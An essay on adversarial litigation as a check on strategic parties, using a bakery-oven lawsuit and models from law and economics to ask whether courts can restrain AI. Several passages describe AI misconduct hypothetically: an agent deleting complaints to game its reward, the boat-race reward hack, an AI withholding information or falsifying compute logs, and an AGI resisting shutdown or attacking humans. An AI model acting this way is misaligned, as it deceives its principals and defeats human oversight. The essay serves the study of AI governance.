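# Adversarial Legal Process as a Defense Against Strategic Parties, Including AI

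## What an adversarial process is and how its parts work

An adversarial process is a procedure in which opposing parties, rather than the judge, gather and present the evidence, and a neutral decider (a judge, jury or arbitrator) rules on the dispute. It is the normal form of trial in the United States, England and other countries whose law descends from English common law. Each side presents the facts that help it and attacks those that help its opponent, and the decider chooses between two one-sided accounts.

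An adversarial process does not rely on the parties' candor, and it has long dealt with strategic parties. A strategic party is any person, firm or AI system that chooses what to say, file or hide to serve its own ends. Some writers conclude that the same process could restrain capable AI systems and the people who use them. Others reply that it works only between opponents of roughly equal ability who act at human speed. Both claims are easier to judge once it is clear how the process works.

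### One lawsuit, step by step

Suppose a bakery in Ohio buys an oven from a manufacturer in Texas. The oven catches fire, and the bakery loses $200,000 in equipment and business. The bakery blames a faulty thermostat, but the manufacturer says nobody at the bakery ever cleaned the oven.

The suit begins with a complaint. According to *Civil Cases*, a public guide from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary, the plaintiff uses this document to describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for relief. Federal jurisdiction is available here because the parties reside in different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The bakery must also serve the complaint (deliver a copy to the manufacturer), and the manufacturer then generally has 21 days to answer. Service guards against a plaintiff suing someone who never hears of the suit and then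 collecting a default judgment, which is a ruling against a party who did not respond. In an emergency, a court may issue a restraining order before the other side knows of the case, but according to U.S. Courts, such an order lasts at most 14 days.

Federal Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). Under Tennessee's state rule, a signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it (Tennessee Courts, *Rule 11.02*). A signer who violates this certification risks a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as paying the opponent's fees or losing the claim. In *Business Guides*, a Supreme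 Court case on an earlier version of the federal rule, Justice O'Connor's majority opinion held clients who sign court papers to the same objective standard of reasonable inquiry, even when they have lawyers.

Before answering the complaint, the manufacturer can file a motion to dismiss. Its lawyer is the bakery's opposing counsel, whose job is to find and expose weaknesses in the bakery's case. U.S. Courts lists the usual arguments: the court has no authority over the dispute or the defendant, service was defective, the complaint describes nothing the law would enforce, or the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a harm of its own connected to the matter. Such motions stop suits in a court that the plaintiff picked for its own convenience, suits by people with no stake, and suits that would fail even if every word of the complaint were true. They do little against lies, because the judge generally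 takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage. An invented defect therefore gets through if the bakery describes it in enough detail.

Discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions, guards against lies and concealment. The bakery asks for test reports and earlier complaints about the thermostat, and the manufacturer asks for cleaning logs. Each can also take depositions, in which a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath while a court reporter makes a word-for-word transcript. The transcript makes it harder for witnesses to change their stories. An engineer who swears in March that he never saw a thermostat fail will find it hard to say in October that he did. But no judge sits in on a deposition, and if a report is missing from the manufacturer's files, the bakery's lawyer has to notice the gap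 and bring a motion about it.

Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favors the party asking. A bluff fails at this stage, as when a bakery has alleged a bad thermostat but found no evidence of one. U.S. Courts reports that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. The evidence and terms of many settlements stay out of public view. In most cases, then, the trial matters because both sides consider how it might go when they negotiate. A party that misleads its opponent into a cheap settlement may never have to defend its story in a courtroom.

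If the bakery reaches trial, it carries the burden of proof, the duty to convince the decider to a set degree. In a civil case, the bakery must show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". A criminal jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors who think the bakery's and manufacturer's accounts are equally likely must therefore find for the manufacturer. The burden guards against claims that rest on suspicion alone, but a defendant may gain a good deal by making the facts unclear, while a plaintiff gains nothing. If the bakery's witnesses finish without proving an essential element of the claim, the manufacturer can ask for a directed verdict, and the judge can end the case there.

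The rules of evidence govern what each side may put before the jurors. Opposing counsel can object to a question that calls for something outside the witness's own knowledge, is unfairly prejudicial or is irrelevant, and if the judge sustains the objection, the witness does not answer. These rules are meant to keep out rumor and appeals to prejudice, but it is less clear whether they also stop skillfully manufactured proof. The court keeps witnesses out of the room until they testify so that they cannot fit their stories to what others have said. After a witness answers questions from the side that called them, the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. The bakery's owner may give her own lawyer a fluent account of the fire, but the manufacturer's lawyer, who has the cleaning log, will ask her about the eleven weeks with no entries. Cross-examination is the main guard against rehearsed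 or selective testimony, but how well it works depends heavily on what the questioner already knows.

In an appeal, a party asks a higher court to correct a lower court's error. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the losing party in a federal trial court normally has a right to appeal, and if the judges hear oral argument, each side usually gets about 15 minutes. Three judges normally decide the case. Court staff assign them at random, and U.S. Courts says that judges play no part in the assignment. Appeals guard against a careless or partial trial judge, and random assignment makes it hard for anyone to choose a friendly panel. They are, however, a poor guard against fraud that went undiscovered at trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, tells litigants that they cannot present new evidence or testimony, so a lie that nobody exposed at trial stays in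 the record. Most of the evidence on how often appeals catch serious errors comes from criminal cases.

### Judges who investigate

Almost every check in the bakery's suit depends on an opponent who notices something and acts on it in time. The main alternative is an inquisitorial process, in which the judge leads the gathering and questioning of evidence. Many courts in continental Europe are closer to this model. A better lawyer should give a rich litigant less of an advantage there, because the judge can ask the questions that a weak lawyer misses. But more depends on the judge's diligence and independence, and a strategic party has one person to mislead instead of two.

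Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, find a related split in how courts approach AI. Common-law courts treat a tool as reliable if its output is accurate in the particular case, and they check this through argument between the parties and sanctions afterward. Chinese courts look for reliability across the whole system and rely on central oversight. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, and Lim and Akdemir discuss the objection that it mixes a difference in procedure with a difference in political regime.

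### How lawyers came to dominate the English criminal trial

The adversarial trial is more recent than it may seem. Until the 1730s, English judges did not let a person on trial for felony have a lawyer, except to argue points of law, and the accused had to answer the accusers in person. Langbein (1999), in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, traces the change to two developments on the prosecution side. Solicitors had begun to investigate cases and prepare witnesses for prosecutors, and a series of statutes from 1692 onward offered rewards that tempted people into false accusations. In the scandals that followed, thief-takers (private bounty hunters) and crooked solicitors invented evidence and coached witnesses to collect the rewards, as Lemmings (2005) recounts in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*. The judges responded by letting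 defense counsel examine and cross-examine witnesses, but counsel took on a much larger role than the judges had granted. They pressed for rules that excluded evidence, and they tested the prosecution's case before the accused spoke. In 1754 the Lord Chief Justice stopped the trial of Elizabeth Woodcock, accused of stealing a few shillings from a drunken man, once her counsel had undermined the victim's evidence. Langbein's essay *The Historical Origins of the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination at Common Law* also attributes that privilege to defense counsel. Parliament gave felony defendants full representation in 1836.

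Langbein's claim that the judges acted to restore a balance is partly conjecture, as Lemmings points out, but the wider change is not much disputed. Shoemaker, in *Representing the Adversary Criminal Trial*, reports that historians agree barristers fundamentally altered the English felony trial. If Langbein is right about the motive, the system's best-known safeguard began as a remedy, after one side had acquired professional help and a financial reason to lie. The remedy was slow to arrive and spread. The judges' concession came some forty years after the first of the reward statutes, and even in 1800 two-thirds of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, had no lawyers. Such a delay was not inevitable, since Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, argues that American jurisdictions extended the right to counsel to felony defendants in the first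 decades of the eighteenth century.

Jurors in the older trials asked questions of their own, and trials lost this too. At a burglary trial in 1732, one juror asked how the defendant had had the nerve to go back to the same house a third time. By the 1820s, according to Lemmings, jurors watched and voted, and lawyers asked the questions.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete instructions

Contracts connect the oven dispute to AI. Economists and legal scholars have held for decades that nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from that finding. Drafters fail to foresee some events, and others cost too much to negotiate or depend on facts that no court could verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting an adjudicator with better information to fill it later. A designer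 who gives an AI system a reward function, the formula that scores its behavior during training, faces much the same limits. In one case the paper cites, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

The paper's central example is a worker who is paid a fee for each box she carries across a room. A vase stands in the way. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking vases will knock it over. A human worker whose contract has the same terms walks around it, because she knows that the written terms are not the whole agreement. Courts and custom add implied terms, and if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI that can read a community's norms and predict what the community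 would penalize, as the worker does. They do not propose programming the right answer about vases into the machine, since the boxes might hold urgent medical supplies or the vase might be sacred.

All this assumes that the gap-fillers are sound. On this account, the two parties accept an incomplete contract because they expect a neutral process to complete it. If so, whoever can sway the process can also sway the terms, though this inference goes beyond the paper. Suppose the bakery's purchase contract doesn't mention cleaning. The court must then decide whether the buyer had to clean the oven monthly, perhaps using expert testimony about the custom of the trade. A manufacturer that wins because it has much better experts has in effect added a clause to the contract after the fire. If an appeals court adopts that reading, it may apply to later buyers too.

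Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a related point about AI systems with aims of their own. A robot that expects its designer to revise its reward might withhold information to keep its current reward. They also borrow from economics a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A judge has formal authority by law, but how much real authority she has depends on what the parties let her learn, which is why discovery and cross-examination matter so much.

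### AI as tool and AI as actor

Two situations need separate treatment. In the first, a person or firm uses AI to litigate. The manufacturer, for example, uses it to search its files, draft motions and prepare questions for the bakery's owner. The manufacturer is still the strategic party, and its aims are familiar, but AI changes how quickly, cheaply and skillfully it can pursue them.

In the other, an AI agent pursues aims that its principal (the person or firm it works for) did not set. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic when its stated reward merely diverges from what people want, so that it does well by its own measure while leaving them worse off. They call it strongly strategic if it can rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate humans. Suppose the manufacturer's customer-service agent is rewarded for keeping the number of open complaints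 low and has been deleting complaints about thermostats. The manufacturer's lawyer makes a reasonable inquiry, finds nothing and signs an answer denying that there were any complaints, which is false even though no human has lied.

An AI system cannot be a party in court today. U.S. Courts lists individuals, organizations, businesses and governmental bodies as possible plaintiffs, and a lawyer or an unrepresented party must sign each federal filing. The bakery can therefore pursue the deleted complaints only through the manufacturer. A penalty against the manufacturer may well lead it to supervise its software more closely, and that could be enough for the weakly strategic agent in this example. But the penalty gives the agent no reason to behave differently unless somebody builds it into the agent's goals, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties such as contract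 damages seem difficult to carry over to AI.

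## The case that existing institutions already withstand self-interested parties

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people already live with something close to AI agents that have their own aims, namely other people. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where their skills sell, goods are cheap and theft is rare. Few would look for weak, sickly and dull inhabitants or compare survey answers about values. Hanson applies the same test to robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, he wants them able and law-abiding, because they will then make good trading partners. Once robots far surpass humans, people will be more like retirees who have moved abroad, with little labor to sell and a need for the locals to respect their savings.

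Hanson thinks that in both periods, a law that humans and robots both accept matters more than shared values. His hopes for the later period depend on robots keeping the peace among themselves with the same law they use toward humans. A robot that joined in robbing humans would then weaken the rules that protect its own property.

### Corporations, governments and the strength of law

Corporations are the obvious precedent for powerful agents with their own goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible for humans, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. Grace points out that corporations pursue goals too, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. Large companies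 can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity.

Grace considers whether corporations might be less dangerous than AI because they consist of humans, who can restrain them, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. She argues that anyone who relies on such a difference has to build it into the argument about AI. That is fair, but it matters a great deal in court that corporations consist of humans. A corporation acts through employees who write emails, testify under oath and sometimes leak, and much of what the bakery could learn in discovery would come from them. The software agent that deleted the thermostat complaints may have had no colleagues to notice the deletion.

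Grace also doubts that intelligence alone is enough to win. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is some evidence that institutions can constrain clever people, although anyone who faces a clever human opponent can usually hire someone just as clever. She notes that incentives keep even very bad people in line most of the time, but she expects incentives to work for a narrower range of values in more capable creatures. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

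One reply to Grace is that she has picked the wrong organizations. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organizations, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear stockpiles and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever ruled everybody, and none seems to last forever, so the record of governments may support either side. The reply still weakens the inference from corporations. Governments would not let a company keep nuclear weapons, and companies may behave as well as they do largely because something stronger constrains them. A judgment binds the oven manufacturer because officials can seize its bank account, which nobody can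 do to a party stronger than the state.

Grace at first doubted Hanson's claim that law could protect humans from superintelligent robots. She came to see law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked in a smaller conflict, which would hold even the strongest parties to it. People who want to rob a minority must get a majority to defect from that commitment at the same time. Recruiting people is dangerous because anyone they approach may inform on them. Members of the majority also have a selfish reason to refuse, because once a majority has robbed one group, everyone will expect it to happen again, and today's robbers may be among the next victims. Neither deterrent depends on human nature, but empathy and conformity may also help to uphold the law, and robots might lack both.

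On this account, a single dominant AI is much worse than many strong ones. An agent more powerful than everyone else combined needs no allies to form a majority. If many AI systems share the power, plotters among them would still struggle to organize, and even a weak human minority might stay safe. Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line, such as one law for humans and another for machines, because everyone could then guess where the others would stop enforcing the law, which is a good reason for Hanson's condition. The historical evidence that weak minorities stay safe is thin, though, since majorities have at times treated criminals, foreigners and hated minorities terribly. Grace thinks these groups still usually fared much better than they would have without law, but says she has not looked into it extensively.

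The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly confident in institutions because they doubt that such a dominant power will appear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They object that utopians and dystopians alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Their argument also depends on timing. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slower process by which people adopt those products and adapt to them. Aalborg University's introduction to the essay for students summarizes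 its view as gradual change over decades, with existing institutions enough to keep humans in control.

This argument does not justify leaving the law alone. As a reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out, it does not extend to laws on harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Slow adoption of AI across the economy also does not guarantee slow adoption in court. A litigant may need only a subscription to an AI tool to file more motions, while a hospital may need years to reorganize its work around one.

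### Getting facts from people who would rather hide them

Courts can punish only the breaches somebody discovers, so the case for relying on courts also needs a reason to think the truth will come out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can learn everything relevant from people who are trying to influence the decision. In their model, the parties can stay silent, but they cannot pass off a false report as true because the decision-maker can verify what they report.

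Suppose the oven manufacturer has tested 100 thermostats of the kind in the bakery's oven. The number of failures is 0, 10, 20 or 30, each equally likely, and the manufacturer wants the judge to believe it is low. If the manufacturer stays silent, a trusting judge assumes the average, 15. A manufacturer with 0 or 10 failures therefore produces its test report, and one with 20 or 30 hides it. A more skeptical judge realizes this and reads silence as 25, the average of 20 and 30. A manufacturer with 20 failures then does better by producing its report. Only the worst result is left, so the judge can read silence as 30, and hiding the report gains the manufacturer nothing. The judge learns the number of failures from one self-interested party, without needing an opposing party.

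Suppose the judge is replaced by a juror who draws no conclusions from silence and believes there were 15 failures until someone proves otherwise. If only the manufacturer had the report, it would keep a bad result from this juror. If the bakery has the report too, the bakery produces it when it shows 20 or 30 failures, and the manufacturer produces it when it shows 0 or 10. Every possible result helps one side, so the juror learns the truth without any special skill. Milgrom and Roberts find that interests this opposed can reduce or even remove the decider's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Competition in general is not enough. If the only other witness were the thermostat's supplier, who also wants the number to look low, the second witness would not help the juror.

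Both results depend heavily on what the participants know. The skeptical judge must know that the manufacturer ran the test and which result it would like her to believe. For the juror to be protected, the bakery must know of the report and be able to prove what it contains. If the bakery has never heard of the test, the juror goes on believing 15 when the true number is 30. The model also does not cover forged evidence.

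Silence also becomes safer if it might be innocent. Suppose half of all manufacturers never run the test and can't prove it. In equilibrium, manufacturers with 20 or 30 failures both keep quiet. The judge knows that two-thirds of the silent manufacturers have no report and that the rest are hiding an average of 25 failures, so her best estimate after silence is about 18. A manufacturer with 30 failures therefore benefits a good deal from the judge's uncertainty, even though she has reasoned perfectly.

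Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, combine this kind of doubt with the cost of producing or hiding evidence. In their basic model, each of two parties may have its own evidence and cannot lie about it. If producing and hiding evidence are both free, a party discloses exactly as much with an opponent as without one, so the decider gains only the evidence the opponent discloses.

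This result changes when disclosing evidence costs money. Lawyers charge to find, check and redact documents, and a party with fairly good evidence may doubt that producing it is worth the fee. If it stays silent, the decider will think somewhat worse of its case. But the party expects the opponent's evidence to move the decider's view back toward the truth on average, so it gains less by paying to produce its own. Each side then discloses less as the other discloses more, and the decider can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. Kartik and colleagues say this qualifies earlier arguments for adversarial procedure.

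If hiding evidence costs more than producing it, the effect reverses. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Under penalties like these, each side's disclosure encourages the other's, and an additional party always helps the decider. So an opponent makes a strategic party more candid only where someone is likely to detect and punish concealment.

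### Why partisans may search harder

In these models the parties either have evidence at the start or do not. Real litigants have to look for it, and Dewatripont and Tirole's "Advocates" (1999) gives a reason to have two partisans do the searching. Evidence for one side tends to cancel out evidence for the other, so a single investigator has little incentive to look for both. Suppose a court pays an investigator only if her findings change the outcome of the case. Once she has found a faulty thermostat, she has a reason to avoid the bakery's cleaning log, since evidence of a dirty oven might cancel out her finding. A flat fee would remove this temptation, but also her financial reason to work hard. Separate lawyers do not have this conflict. The bakery's lawyer gains by finding the fault, the manufacturer's lawyer gains by finding the missing log entries, and the court sees both.

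However, partisanship can also reduce disclosure. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2009) models a decider who relies on an adviser with the same underlying goals but a different opinion about the facts. The more they disagree, the harder the adviser works to get information, partly because she wants to persuade the decider, but the less she reveals of what she finds. A court that relies on zealous advocates therefore needs a way to obtain the information they withhold. It also needs advocates on both sides who can afford to search for information, which matters a great deal in the contest model, where each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its opponent's.

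Laboratory comparisons of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures give mixed results. In the 1970s the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker and their colleagues ran simulated disputes under both. Participants tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer, and opposed presentations weakened the influence of deciders' prior expectations. In another of their experiments, participants in the role of lawyer could pay for further facts about a case, and those whose client had the weaker facts searched harder than neutral investigators did. As a result, the decider heard a more evenly balanced case than the facts warranted. That may be welcome if the aim is to protect the weaker party, but it is a defect if that party is in the wrong.

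Block and co-authors (2000) tested more directly how well each procedure uncovers a hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. This fits the theory, since a bakery that has never heard of the thermostat test cannot ask for the report. None of these experiments involved AI, but an AI system that hides its plans leaves its opponent with no clue to them, which is the condition that favored the inquisitorial procedure.

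### How traders enforce promises without a court

Some communities get strategic people to keep their word with little help from judges. The problem they face is a prisoner's dilemma, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates with a trade between a buyer and a seller. Each gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, that party gets 0 and the cheater gets 5. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so strangers who cannot enforce the bargain will not trade, and both miss out on the gains.

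Reputation can solve the problem. Suppose a known cheat finds no further partners and so gets 1 each time instead of 3. By cheating, she gains 2 extra now but loses 2 in every later trade she would have made. She has a reason to stay honest if she expects more than one further trade on average. Those trades can be with other people, provided they hear about the cheating.

Much of the work on trading communities concerns how traders learn who has cheated. Milgrom, North and Weingast explained the law merchant, the private commercial courts of medieval Europe, this way. In their model, judges cannot seize anyone's goods, but they record who has failed to pay a judgment. A trader can consult a judge before a deal and refuse to deal with anyone who still owes. Traders have a reason to ask, because only those who did can bring a complaint later. Bernstein found a modern counterpart among New York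 diamond dealers, who take disputes to their trade club's arbitrators. The club tells its members who has not paid, and a dealer whom nobody trusts gets little business. Ellickson found that ranchers and their neighbors in rural California mostly settled damage by stray cattle through local norms of neighborliness, backed by gossip and minor retaliation, and paid little attention to the law. In financial markets, some investors also profit by exposing fraud.

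These systems work because people can identify a cheat, news of cheating travels, and the cheat needs the community more than the proceeds of one fraud. Salib and Goldstein agree with Ellickson that informal norms are highly effective in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. But they expect an economy with advanced AI to be complex, widespread and conducted at arm's length, which makes formal law vital. Identity would be a further difficulty, because the operator of a disgraced AI agent might be able to relaunch it under a new name in minutes, while a diamond dealer cannot easily take on a new identity. Reputation would then restrain the agent only if other traders could link it to its past or to an owner with something to lose.

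### Contracts and property for AI

Hanson would put robots and humans under the same law. Salib and Goldstein ask what that law would have to contain, and they do not think present law is adequate. They focus on artificial general intelligence, which they define as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a strong incentive to turn it off or reprogram it, and the system has a strong incentive to resist.

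They model this conflict as another prisoner's dilemma, with larger payoffs. Humans and AI get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threats of legal punishment do little to deter the AI, because it already expects its owner to turn it off.

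Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted too fragile. Such a right transfers value from humans to AI, and on the original numbers a transfer of 1,500 prevents conflict. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans still have 3,500. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, and the AI would then have reason to attack them.

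Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort suits, as corporations already can. An AI might supply a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the trading game, if a court makes a cheater pay damages, her payoff falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 she would get by being honest. Each trade is small, but after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Cities in India with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, for example, have less religious conflict today. In such cases, however, neither side could expect to replace the other's labor entirely.

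The model makes two important assumptions: that future gains count as much as present ones, and that courts discover breaches. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just raise the number of trades required, but discounting can also cap the total gains. If each trade had a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total would be only 3,000, and attacking would yield more. Detection matters because, on the same payoffs, a cheat who escapes gets 5 and one who loses in court gets 2, so honesty is the better choice only if courts catch and correct at least two breaches in three.

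The proposal also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why they might. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire humans, even if it were better than them at every task. But if the AI were short of energy, which humans also need to survive, it would have a reason to get rid of them. Even when trade is worth more than war to both sides, peace is not certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first.

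Salib and Goldstein concede that no grant of rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. Rights might help a weaker system reach that point, since it could use its earnings to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and would set penalties by how far a violation moved the AI toward being ungovernable. The proposal partly answers Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's doubt about whether external penalties can carry over to AI, because an AI that owns property, and needs it to pursue its goals, has something for a court to take. But enforcement relies on disclosure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to log their computing use and report to regulators, and an AI breaking the rules would have good reason to falsify the log.

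## The objection that these defenses need comparable opponents and human speed

An AI system that falsifies its computing log will get away with it unless someone notices the false entries and can prove they are false. The legal scholar Marc Galanter doubted that most litigants can match a strong opponent in court, even a human one. In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), he distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and large manufacturers, who litigate many similar cases, from one-shotters, such as a person hurt in a car crash, who rarely go to court. Repeat players are usually richer, but Galanter thought experience alone would give them an advantage, even under neutral law and an honest judge.

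The oven manufacturer has most of the advantages he describes. It wrote the purchase contract and decided which records to keep, with earlier lawsuits in mind. If it has defended fifty oven claims, its lawyers already have the experts, draft motions and research that the bakery must pay for, and they may know the court's clerks. The manufacturer can also risk losing a single case because it cares mainly about its average result over many. A bakery that will close unless it recovers something may take a poor settlement to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

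Galanter thought courts add to these advantages because they are passive and overloaded. A passive court waits for someone to complain and leaves each side to find its own evidence, as if both were equally able to do so. An overloaded court makes both sides wait, which hurts the party that needs the money more than the party that is holding it. Galanter called his essay speculation, and he knew that some repeat players are poor and some one-shotters are rich. The advantages he described don't depend on anyone lying, so rules against lying would not remove them.

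### The same argument about AI

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal technology. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that normal legal methods will not be enough to regulate AI if it develops as its builders and investors expect. She still wants to rely on law, but complains that debates about AI concentrate on which rules to adopt and neglect the registries, identities and institutions needed to apply any rule.

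Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make a similar point about markets. Contract law, company law and the private records traders use to avoid cheats were all "built by and for human agents". A record of past cheating, such as the diamond dealers' list of defaulters, protects traders only if the cheat cannot alter it, and AI agents might be able to erase or falsify theirs. They cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records. Cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players in that model, although players with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it.

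The legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to use courts as well as answer to them. In one example from *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), an agent buys market data for a startup and sues when the seller fails to deliver. AI agents have no standing to sue today, but one could recruit a human to act for it, and several websites already let AI agents hire people. The seller would then face a lawsuit brought in a human's name but run by an AI agent.

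The objection consists of three independent claims. An AI system, or a person using one, may outmatch the opposing party, outmatch the judge or jury, or do harm before anyone starts a case.

### Outmatching the opponent

A party can outmatch its opponent by knowing things the opponent cannot find out. The bakery's expert can buy an identical oven, heat it and take the thermostat apart. Hadfield points out that outsiders cannot do this with the most advanced AI models. Training one costs tens of millions of dollars or more, the methods are trade secrets, and a smaller model may not behave like a larger one. An outsider can send test questions to the company's system, but the answers give an incomplete picture, and the company may change the model afterward.

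Discovery could partly close the gap by forcing the company to hand over its records. But discovery yields only what the opponent knows. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code. The model then advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman, and nobody knows quite why. A developer could answer every deposition question honestly and still be unable to explain what its system did.

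Cost is the other main source of advantage, and the contest model, in which relative effort sets the odds, shows how much it could matter. Economists call the version used here a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Let x be the hours of legal work the bakery buys and y the hours the manufacturer buys, at costs of c1 and c2 per hour. A merit weight, m, measures how far the facts favor the bakery. If m is 3, an hour of work for the bakery persuades the court as much as three hours for the manufacturer. The bakery's chance of winning is

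p = mx / (mx + y)

Each side pays its own lawyers, and V is the amount at stake. Each keeps buying hours until the next one costs as much as it adds to that side's expected result. For the bakery and the manufacturer respectively, this gives

V · my / (mx + y)² = c1

V · mx / (mx + y)² = c2

Dividing the first equation by the second gives y/x = c1/c2, or c1x = c2y. In equilibrium, then, the two sides spend the same amount of money, and the side with cheaper hours gets more work for it. Putting this ratio back into the formula for p gives

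p = m·c2 / (m·c2 + c1)

With m at 3 and $200,000 at stake, the results are as follows.

| Manufacturer's cost per hour, relative to the bakery's | Bakery's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Value of the claim to the bakery after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | $37,500 | $112,500 |
| One third | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One tenth | 23% | $35,500 | $10,700 |

A threefold cost advantage cancels a threefold advantage on the facts. If AI cuts the manufacturer's costs to a tenth and leaves the bakery's unchanged, the bakery loses about three times in four despite having the better case. Legal bills hardly change, so the problem would not show up in the parties' spending. The effect on settlement is even larger. At equal costs, the bakery should refuse any offer below $112,500, but once the manufacturer's costs fall, it should accept anything above about $10,700. Since most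 civil cases end before trial, the lower settlement may matter more than the lower chance of winning at trial.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real courts. The model assumes that the judge simply weighs what the parties submit. But an active judge asks her own questions and discounts repetition, so a tenth motion adds less than the first. A simple way to represent this is to replace each side's hours with their square root. The bakery's chance then falls only from 75 to 49 percent when the manufacturer's costs drop to a tenth.

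More legal work also cannot change some facts, such as whether the thermostat's serial number belongs to a batch that the supplier recalled. Suppose half of all cases like the bakery's contain a fact that settles the matter in its favor, and the contest decides the rest. The bakery then wins about 62 percent of the time, even against an opponent whose costs are a tenth of its own. This assumes that the fact reaches the court, and a manufacturer with cheap labor may use some of that labor to keep the fact out.

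Other omissions make the model overstate the weaker side's chances. In the model, the bakery can spend as much as is worthwhile, but a small business may not have $35,500 for lawyers. If it can raise only $10,000, its chance of winning against the low-cost manufacturer falls to about 12 percent. The model also gives both sides the same $200,000 stake, but a manufacturer that expects more claims about the same thermostat has more to lose and will fight harder.

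### Outmatching the decider

The juror in Milgrom and Roberts's theory needs no special skill as long as both sides have the test report, but in the theory she can check the report once she sees it. If the report is a long statistical analysis of an AI system's internal records, both sides may be unable to prove anything in terms she can follow.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost discusses a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited powers of government, which is very different from an AI that litigates, but much of the reasoning applies to both because it concerns what an overseer must be able to understand. Judicial review, for example, assumes that a court can tell whether an agency has exceeded its authority.

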